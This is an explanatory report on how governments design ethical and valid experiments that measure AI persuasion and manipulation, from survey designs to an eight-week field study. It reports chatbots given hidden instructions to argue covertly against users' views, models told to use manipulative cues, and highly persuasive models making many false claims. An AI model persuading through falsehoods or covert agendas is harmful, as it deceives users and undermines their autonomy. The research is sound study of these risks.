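# Designing Ethical and Valid Public-Sector Experiments on AI-Driven Influence

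## What these experiments are and why governments run them

An experiment on AI-driven influence measures how far an AI system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through its writing or conversation. Researchers randomly assign some people to receive the AI's arguments and others to receive something neutral, then compare the two groups. Political scientists have long tested advertisements and doorstep canvassing in much the same way. Governments have now entered the field because of chatbots, most visibly the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) has a standing programme of such studies.

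The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives the reason for that programme. As people hand more decisions to AI systems, those systems may become able to steer behaviour, which would erode individual autonomy and, at scale, could destabilise society. Officials who write election-security or online-safety policy need measurements that show whether the effect is large or trivial. An AISI researcher writes in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that such policy decisions "now have measured effect sizes to work from".

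Experiments with real people can measure whether an AI model changes anyone's mind. Developers already run automated tests, known as benchmarks, but these score only the text a model produces. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, argues that such tests are incomplete because an attempt at influence succeeds only if a human changes their mind. Simulated users could stand in for humans, but only to the extent that they respond as real people do.

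### A small experiment, step by step

Suppose a transport ministry wants to know whether a chatbot can shift opinion on lowering the speed limit in towns. It pays 1,000 adults from an online panel and asks each how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the limit should come down. It then randomly assigns 500 of them to discuss the limit with a chatbot instructed to argue for lowering it, and the other 500 to chat with the same model about gardening. Everyone then answers the speed-limit question again.

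This is a survey experiment because it all happens inside an online questionnaire, with people who signed up for it. A field experiment would put the chatbot where people ordinarily come across one, such as in a messaging app.

Assigning topics at random lets the ministry isolate the chatbot's effect. If people chose their own topic, those who picked speed limits would probably already care more about roads, and nobody could separate that from the effect of the chatbot. Under random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, driving habits and everything the ministry didn't ask about, so a gap too wide to be explained by chance must come from the conversation.

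The gardening chat is a placebo conversation. People's answers can change because they are asked the same question twice, spend ten minutes typing to a friendly chatbot, or hear about a bad crash that afternoon. The gardening group has these experiences too, so subtracting its answers from the other group's removes their effects. Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of guessing what the researchers are looking for, which only people who have just heard a dozen arguments for a lower limit can do.

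The choice of comparison group also determines what an experiment measures. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave their comparison group a neutral, non-political chat, so their figures measure the effect of persuasion compared with no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards to read, so their figures measure the effect of a chatbot compared with one-sided written material. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

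Suppose the speed-limit group finishes at an average of 57 and the gardeners at 51. The effect is 6 percentage points, meaning points on the 0–100 scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) calculates effects this way, as the difference between the two groups' average opinions after treatment. Because the figure is an average, it doesn't mean that 6% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved six points, or one person in ten may have moved sixty and the rest not at all.

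Other studies use seven-point scales or count pounds donated. To compare results across studies, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers are spread. If the SD of the speed-limit answers is 25, the effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD. But on a question where people mostly agree and the SD is only 15, the same six points become 0.4 SD, although the chatbot moved people no further.

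The estimate is also subject to chance error. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 25, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 points. Adjusting for people's answers to the question asked beforehand can narrow this interval without adding participants. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained SD from 25 to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 8 points.

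Two safeguards come before data collection. The first is preregistration, a public, dated plan of the design and analysis. It lets outsiders see which comparison the researchers planned to make before they knew the results. This matters because the ministry could also analyse women, drivers, under-30s and other groups separately. If it tests twenty such groups at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one false positive even if the chatbot affects no one. The second safeguard is ethics review, in which a committee examines what participants will know, what could harm them and whether the knowledge gained would justify the risk. Two university committees and an internal AISI board approved the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who also preregistered it and obtained informed consent.

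### Persuasion and manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues draw the same distinction but treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and call the benign kind "rational persuasion".

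The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between persuasion and manipulation contentious in practice, and philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential account equates manipulation with hidden influence. That explains misdirection well but has trouble explaining guilt trips and nagging, since the target of a guilt trip usually notices it. Selective use of accurate information may also be manipulative. If the ministry's chatbot cites only genuine studies that favour a lower limit, sensible people will disagree about whether it has manipulated anyone.

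An attitude scale can't settle the disagreement, because it shows that people's attitudes changed but not how. If the chatbot had invented a statistic about child deaths, the ministry might still see scores of 57 against 51. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy".

To measure manipulation more directly, they had a second language model search the transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency, and checked its results against human annotations. They also randomised the instructions given to the model that participants talked to. Some participants talked to a model that was told to use such cues in pursuit of a covert goal. Others talked to a model that had the covert goal but was not told to use the cues and was instructed not to deceive. Comparing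 these groups shows what the instruction to manipulate adds. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of manipulation, because a model told to manipulate still offers reasons too, and the other model may use manipulative cues without being told to.

Measuring manipulation poses an ethical problem as well as a technical one. Some definitions of manipulation, including legal ones, depend on harm to the target, and Akbulut and colleagues hold that deliberately causing participants real harm is indefensible. So researchers can measure persuasion directly, but they must infer manipulation from the change in attitude, the content of the transcript and a judgement about which tactics count. A public body that publishes a "manipulation rate" should also publish the definition it used.

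### What a public body can do

A public body can run an experiment itself, commission one to its own specification, fund outside researchers, or require a developer to test its own system.

AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, is the leading example of a body that runs its own experiments. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the manipulation of human behaviour among the most serious risks it works on, alongside cyberthreats and chemical and biological weapons. Its "human influence" research covers open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. Most of this research consists of lab-based studies with human participants. Gausen reports in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that nearly 100,000 people have taken part in her AISI team's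 studies.

The European Union's AI Office, which monitors general-purpose AI models, planned to commission work through a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. One lot concerned harmful manipulation, and the work included building evaluation tools. Governments also fund evaluation research that is not specific to persuasion. A notice on the British procurement site Contracts Finder (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract for administering an AISI fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* sets out an EU research call on assessment methods.

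The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it expects developers always to assess four named risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists potential for harmful manipulation as one of them. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes under harmful manipulation but found the language too abstract to act on, and asked for concrete threats such as messages that discourage people from voting. A developer can design an experiment around that threat far more easily than around "democratic processes".

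The roles differ mainly in who designs the study and who answers to the participants. When a government requires a test, the developer does both, and it has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. The manipulation results in the documentation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 model rely on methods from the company's own study, which was supervised by its internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics. Public bodies have a similar conflict of interest. AISI supported the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of the researchers were affiliated with AISI, and its own Research Assurance Board approved the study alongside an Oxford committee.

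### Realism, respect and harm

An experiment on influence has to meet three conflicting demands, whoever runs it. It should be realistic enough for the results to hold outside the study. It should respect its participants, which ordinarily means telling them what they are joining and letting them refuse. And it should not cause the harm it sets out to measure.

The transport ministry runs into the conflict between validity and ethics as soon as it tries to improve its design. Participants who know that the study is about persuasion may resist the chatbot's arguments or pretend to be persuaded. Hiding the purpose makes their reactions more natural but their consent less informed. Putting the chatbot in a messaging app without telling users would be more realistic still, but nobody would have consented. The most realistic version would run in the week before a local referendum on speed limits,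 and it might change the result. Asking about an imaginary rule in an imaginary town would be honest and safe, but the ministry would learn very little because participants would have no stake in the answer.

Published designs trade these goods off against one another. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to measure actions as well as opinions, so they let participants give up part of a bonus payment for a civic charity, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and in the policy studies the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them looking up the charity. The stakes felt real and nobody took a questionable supplement, but the researchers had to deceive participants and then correct the deception in a debriefing with a compulsory quiz. The researchers concede that an online study without real-world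 harm is still some way from real life.

AISI took a different approach in one of its studies of deception. It built a game in which a "detective" questions a hidden player to work out that player's gender, while the player has instructions either to lie or to tell the truth. Humans and AI systems play both roles. The game raises few objections about respect or harm because its players expect lies, but this also makes them different from real fraud victims, who don't.

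### When the experimenter is the state

University researchers and companies face all of this too. A state brings two further difficulties.

A government has power over the people it studies. It taxes and polices them, pays some of them benefits and decides whether others may stay in the country. Someone invited to take part by the office that handles their benefit claim may doubt that they can refuse without consequences, even if the consent form says they can. Recruiting through a commercial panel, as the AISI studies on political persuasion did, reduces this problem but leaves out people who would never join a panel.

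The other difficulty is that governments themselves want to persuade people. Simon notes that public bodies could use persuasive AI to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking, and that politicians could use it to steer votes. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) classes manipulation as a form of power. A government's use of that power is especially awkward because voters rely on their judgement to hold the government to account. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) name nation states among the actors that could use persuasive AI to consolidate their influence.

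Research that helps a state protect its citizens from AI-driven influence would also help it influence them. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with participants to train a model that selects the replies most likely to change someone's mind. For the 2026 study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds all but a few example transcripts, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because transcripts annotated with outcomes could train persuasion models. That is prudent, but it leaves the state with material that outsiders can't examine. According to its documents, AISI also shares findings with national security partners and cannot publish the full scope of its methods, and the researcher writing for Falling Walls mentions presenting the persuasion work to the British intelligence community. Sharing the work with intelligence agencies has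 an obvious defensive purpose, since they deal with foreign influence campaigns. None of these sources describes the state using the results to influence its own public, but a citizen would have little evidence with which to check.

Running no experiments also has a drawback, because a government without its own measurements depends on figures from the companies that sell the systems. Some existing designs suggest how to make a state's experiments more trustworthy. The 2025 study drew on a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Akbulut and colleagues had their models argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others, so the policy study favored neither side. The transport ministry's experiment falls short of this standard because it tests a one-sided case, possibly for the ministry's own policy, and the ministry will own 500 transcripts that show which arguments worked.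 The ministry should at least have the chatbot argue both sides and let someone else keep the transcripts.

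## Measuring persuasion in survey experiments

The transport ministry's speed-limit study follows a standard design. Researchers have used versions of it to study conspiracy beliefs, voters in three national elections and opinions on political issues. The largest of these studies, the AI Security Institute's *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), or the levers study, covered 707 issues. It is a good guide to the design because later researchers have reused its methods and its prompts, the written instructions that tell an AI model how to behave.

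### The design step by step

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited UK adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Volunteers had to pass a short writing test, which keeps out some bots and people who don't read the questions. Such tests belong before random assignment, because the conversation may make some participants careless, and removing people afterwards can then unbalance the groups. Those who passed read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model.

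Each participant then received one issue at random, rated their agreement with statements about it on three 0–100 scales, and explained their view in writing. Using three ratings makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one statement. The first answers also narrow the margin of error and show who started out opposed. Someone who already answers 98 has almost no room to move up, so the researchers picked positions with moderate public support for their first ten issues.

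The researchers then randomly assigned who would hear a persuasive case. A computer separately randomized the AI model, the persuasion strategy and whether the model received personal information about the participant. If the researchers had paired storytelling with one model and statistics with another, they couldn't have separated the effect of the strategy from that of the model.

The conversation lasted between two and ten turns, a turn being one message from each side. Participants earned their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. If researchers use a placebo conversation, it should be about something unrelated to the issue. A chat about road deaths would be a poor placebo for the ministry, because it might raise support for lower limits and hide part of the effect.

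Afterwards, everyone answered the same attitude questions with the same wording, so a change in wording couldn't explain a change in the answers. Participants then rated the conversation and were debriefed.

A follow-up survey helps distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing reaction. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to the model GPT-4o remained. The researchers calculated this using only people who answered both times, so the decline could not have come from a change in who responded.

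### What raised persuasion, and what happened to accuracy

The levers study consisted of three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, run between December 2024 and May 2025. In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinion 9.4 points towards its side.

Larger models persuaded people somewhat better. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that gap to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large amount of text.

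The researchers did their own post-training with the reply-selecting model mentioned earlier, which chose from at least twelve candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' initial effect of 7.3 points and made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

Personalisation, a common concern about AI and elections, added 0.4 points, less than the difference made by the model's instructions. A prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple prompt in some cases.

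However, the facts were often wrong. The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it received the information prompt. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. Conversations in these conditions contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

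It doesn't follow that falsehoods persuade better than facts. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a fairly weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A public body should still check the factual claims in its transcripts, because attitude scores alone would make a model that persuades people with invented statistics look successful.

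### Chatbots against expert humans

The 2026 expert comparison tested whether people could persuade as well as AI. Across four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. To encourage effort, the researchers let the elite debaters, who included four world champions, choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000.

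| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

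The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from volume rather than special rhetorical skill. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, they can't tell which matters more.

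Whether participants felt a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### From attitudes to actions

Moving a survey slider takes almost no effort, and people hold many opinions they never act on. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured behaviour as well as opinions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models argued for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form.

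The conversation increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. An apparent effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money was less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the child-poverty petition was excluded.

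The effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on signing. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to predict.

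The information prompt was the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at producing signatures. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already did. The researchers checked whether this split arose because sympathisers had no room left to move up the attitude scale, and found that it did not. Changing an opponent's mind and getting a sympathiser to act therefore seem to be different tasks, and a study that measures only attitudes can easily miss the second.

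The fourth experiment in the expert comparison measured charitable giving. Participants talked to an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outperformed canvassers from the same firm at both changing opinions and raising donations, but this doesn't show that attitudes reliably predict action. The donation study used a different prompt, which stressed what each gift achieves because earlier work had linked that emphasis to action. The sums were also small, and the researchers had given participants the money minutes before. If the transport ministry wants to know whether drivers slow down or residents respond to a consultation, it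 should measure those behaviours directly.

### Guessing the purpose and dropping out

Since a placebo conversation can't remove the effect of guessing what the researchers want, some of the ministry's six points might be politeness.

Researchers can check whether participants are answering to please them by telling a random subset the hypothesis and seeing whether their answers differ. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson (2019) did this with more than 12,000 people and found that it didn't change the treatment effects. That is reassuring, but their work predates today's chatbots, and people may feel more obliged to a friendly conversation partner than to a questionnaire. It also helps to measure outcomes that require participants to give money or effort, because they are then less likely to act out of politeness alone.

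Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that they still found an effect when they resurveyed participants five to ten months after the conversation, which is hard to explain if people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But this argument covers only the part of the effect that lasted, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points. Either forgetting or initial politeness could account for the other 11 points.

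Drop-out can bias the estimated effect when it differs between groups. If people who hate being lectured abandon the speed-limit chat, those who remain will be easier to persuade, and the chatbot will seem more persuasive than it is. In the levers study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when Hackenburg and colleagues replaced each missing final attitude with the person's original one, which assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind.

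For the expert comparison, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how much uneven dropout could have distorted the result. Suppose 480 people in the ministry's gardening group finish but only 456 in the speed-limit group do. The ministry removes 24 people from the gardening group, and calculates the effect separately with the highest scorers removed and with the lowest scorers removed. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the gardening group's average of 51 becomes about 48.3 or 53.7. The effect then lies between 3.3 and 8.7 points, before allowing for chance error. The method assumes that the speed-limit chat made some people drop out and kept nobody who would otherwise have left. In the expert comparison, even the lower bounds on the AI's lead were above zero.

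### Unequal comparisons

To claim that AI persuades better than something else, researchers have to decide what a fair alternative would be. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared them with campaign-style videos. On whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and a human advocate on video raised it by 13.5. (These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with average movements on a 0–100 scale.)

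The video ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, and participants had to write replies. The comparison would be useful to a campaign choosing between the two products. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI is better at persuading than a human, because format, length and effort differed as well as the speaker.

The study's other human comparison was weaker. A technical fault turned the video about the minimum wage into a blank page, so the researchers counted the people who saw it as part of the comparison group. They then used an estimate from an earlier experiment, reweighted to match their new sample. The estimates were 5.9 points for the human video and 13.6 for the chatbots. Reweighting can correct only for differences between the samples that the researchers measured, such as age.

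The models can be compared more directly with one another because they all used the same chat format. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. On the minimum wage in the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a net 16.7% of people and Grok 4 a net 10.7%. With standard errors of 1.4 points, that gap is clear, but GPT-5's 14.5% is too close to Claude's result to rank the two firmly.

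The remedy is to change one feature at a time. In the levers study, some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation moved it 2.9 points more. For the same reason, the expert comparison included an AI limited to human speed and length. A ministry that can run only one comparison should test its chatbot against whatever it would replace, such as the current leaflet, and describe the result as a comparison of those two things.

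### Participants who use AI and models that change

A survey can't measure human opinion if an AI system supplies the answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. They found AI assistance in 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted ones. They also cite an estimate that fully automated AI agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

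The share of AI-assisted answers can vary widely by survey platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI assistance in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, in surveys with 250 responses in total. At Prolific's rates, AI assistance probably distorts an average effect only slightly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which assistance in 10% of submissions reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 SD.

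Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text, so it misses AI use on the attitude scales used in persuasion research. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other closed answers. Payment rules did not deter workers either, since researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which workers had used AI against explicit instructions.

Researchers can disable copying and pasting, as in the expert comparison, and record keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin recommend. They can also screen out workers who have given suspicious answers across several studies. A question about a short video looks promising for detecting automated agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed such a check but only 17% of AI agents did. Agents will improve, so a public body should test its checks against current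 agents shortly before the experiment starts.

Another problem is that developers update and withdraw the models under study. The two versions of GPT-4o in the levers study differed by 3.5 points, so naming only "GPT-4o" doesn't identify which version the researchers tested. Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment partly because new models had overtaken those in the first within months.

Even findings about persuasion techniques may not carry over. Chen and colleagues reused the levers study's information prompt and found no overall benefit. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, while the Claude models were slightly more persuasive with it. The American setting and different issues may explain some of the disagreement with the British results, but not why the prompt helped some models and hurt others within the same experiment.

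A public body should record the exact model version, the dates, the full prompts and the settings. It should run all groups at the same time, so that a model update partway through affects every comparison equally. Including an open-source model that it can store and rerun gives later studies a fixed reference point. It also needs to check that the models followed its instructions. In one of Chen and colleagues' conversations, Claude declined to argue for its assigned side and presented both sides instead.

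### One conversation, in text

Most of these figures describe opinions measured minutes after a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The levers study found 36% to 42% remaining at one month, but the two results can't be combined into a single curve of decline because the studies used different models, issues and participants.

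A good follow-up also recontacts the comparison group, because opinions drift for other reasons, and compares each later result with the immediate effect among the same people. About 2,800 of the roughly 4,000 participants in the attitude experiments completed the later survey, at similar rates whether they had talked to a human or an AI. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but a public body could easily preregister its own. A single-conversation design can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or wear off.

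Text also favours the AI. Nobody can speak 294 words in a second, so a phone call would remove the advantage that seems to explain why the AI beat the debaters. But a voice might build trust that text can't. Most evidence on format comes from human messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent work that found only a small benefit from video over text. A government worried about automated phone calls should therefore test phone calls. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were also strangers, whereas people often take advice from someone they know.

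### What the result licenses

Even with every remedy in place, a survey experiment measures only what happens after a paid participant has agreed to take part, opened the chat and given a political argument several minutes of attention. AISI cautions that it "remains unclear" how far people would hold such conversations voluntarily. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) make the same point about survey designs in general in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They measured an effect of 0.36 SD from one openly persuasive conversation in a survey, compared with 0.034 SD from eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use.

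The transport ministry could accurately report that paid panel members assigned to a ten-minute text chat with a named version of the model were, on average, six points more supportive of a lower limit straight afterwards than those who chatted about gardening. This is useful evidence of what the system can do once a persuasive conversation takes place. The ministry could not justifiably claim that releasing the chatbot would raise national support by six points, because the experiment did not measure how many people would start the conversation.

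## Why effects shrink in ordinary life, and how to measure them there

Survey experiments guarantee a conversation about the topic, but in ordinary life most people never start one. Velez and colleagues wanted to know how persuasive a chatbot is when that conversation isn't guaranteed. They built a chatbot service, recruited thousands of people to use it for everyday tasks, and instructed the chatbot to argue covertly with some of them. They also ran a conventional survey experiment on part of the same sample to compare the two methods.

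### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota; 4,423 enrolled, and 3,160 were active enough to enter the experiment. The service worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and people could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They spent the first four weeks getting used to it and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.

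The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 people to a covert group. For eight weeks, this group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version over the same period. The researchers had assigned 632 of these other participants to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, and everyone else to have a placebo conversation about autumn. About 81% of each group answered that survey. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

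Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. If the final survey had been a ballot on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the overt conversation 21%.

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It is significant in the one-sided test that the researchers preregistered, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect, and the weekly estimates did not grow over time, as they should have if the arguments' effects were accumulating.

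Most of the time, the chatbot had no chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money-related questions on the home page. At the earlier pace, reaching the same number of people would have taken another 11 weeks.

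The covert group still rated the service as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13 SD) than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were all paid for ten conversations a week, so their message count is weak evidence of whether ordinary customers would leave.

### Fewer conversations and a weaker message

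The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect, an average over everyone in the covert group, including those who never heard an argument. To find the effect among those reached, the researchers divided it by 0.51, because assignment raised the share of final-survey respondents who had heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side.) That gives about 0.07 SD.

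The overt effect is about ten times the covert one (0.36 ÷ 0.034). A factor of about two arises because the covert chatbot reached only half its group (1 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2). The remaining factor of about five (0.36 ÷ 0.07) comes from a weaker effect on the people who did hear an argument. So even if the covert chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would probably have been much smaller than that of one overt conversation.

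The division assumes that the covert instructions changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If a hedged mention also changed opinions, the true effect among those reached is below 0.07 SD.

The covert effect was weaker partly because the conversations that raised basic income gave it a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Forgetting probably matters too, because the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. For people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. However, the researchers chose this subgroup after the fact, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

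It is less clear whether hearing more arguments would have persuaded people more. The third of participants who were predicted, from their earlier chats, to offer the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but Velez and colleagues found no sign that they were more persuaded. This estimate is imprecise, however, and a one-SD increase in predicted openings could have raised the effect by as much as 0.038 SD, more than doubling it.

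In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers guaranteed conversations with a covert chatbot by paying participants to discuss social media with it during the first four weeks. For a random half, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. After three weeks 0.10 SD remained, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the test ended, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. The topic and the comparison group differ from those in the main experiment, but the result suggests that hiding a chatbot's agenda does not greatly reduce its influence once people are discussing the subject.

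The choice of participants may widen the gap further. Before launch, the researchers tested overt conversations about basic income on Prolific workers. These moved opinion by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with another, compared with the 0.36 SD they later found among voters. Paid panel members may be easier to persuade, or the voters may have had firmer opinions by then because the researchers had been asking them about basic income for weeks.

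### How many people a field experiment needs

Smaller effects need far larger samples. For two groups of equal size and no adjustment for earlier answers, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the true effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

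| True effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 (one overt conversation) | about 120 |
| 0.24 (the transport ministry's survey) | about 270 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of covert persuasion) | about 13,600 |

Because the formula squares the effect, one that is ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many people.

Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison, far fewer than 27,200. They compensated by measuring each person's view of basic income six times before the experiment. Adjusting for those answers cut the standard error from about 0.04 SD to 0.018 SD. Even so, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical study would miss it about half the time on a two-sided test. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 5,600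 completed surveys, which, at the same response rates, means emailing some 11 million voters.

A government that runs a field experiment to reassure the public may miss a real effect. If the transport ministry tested its chatbot in ordinary use with 500 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects above 0.18 SD, or about 0.11 SD after adjusting for earlier answers. It would almost certainly find "no significant effect", even if the chatbot were several times as persuasive as the covert one. The ministry should publish the range of effects it can rule out and avoid claiming that the chatbot had no effect.

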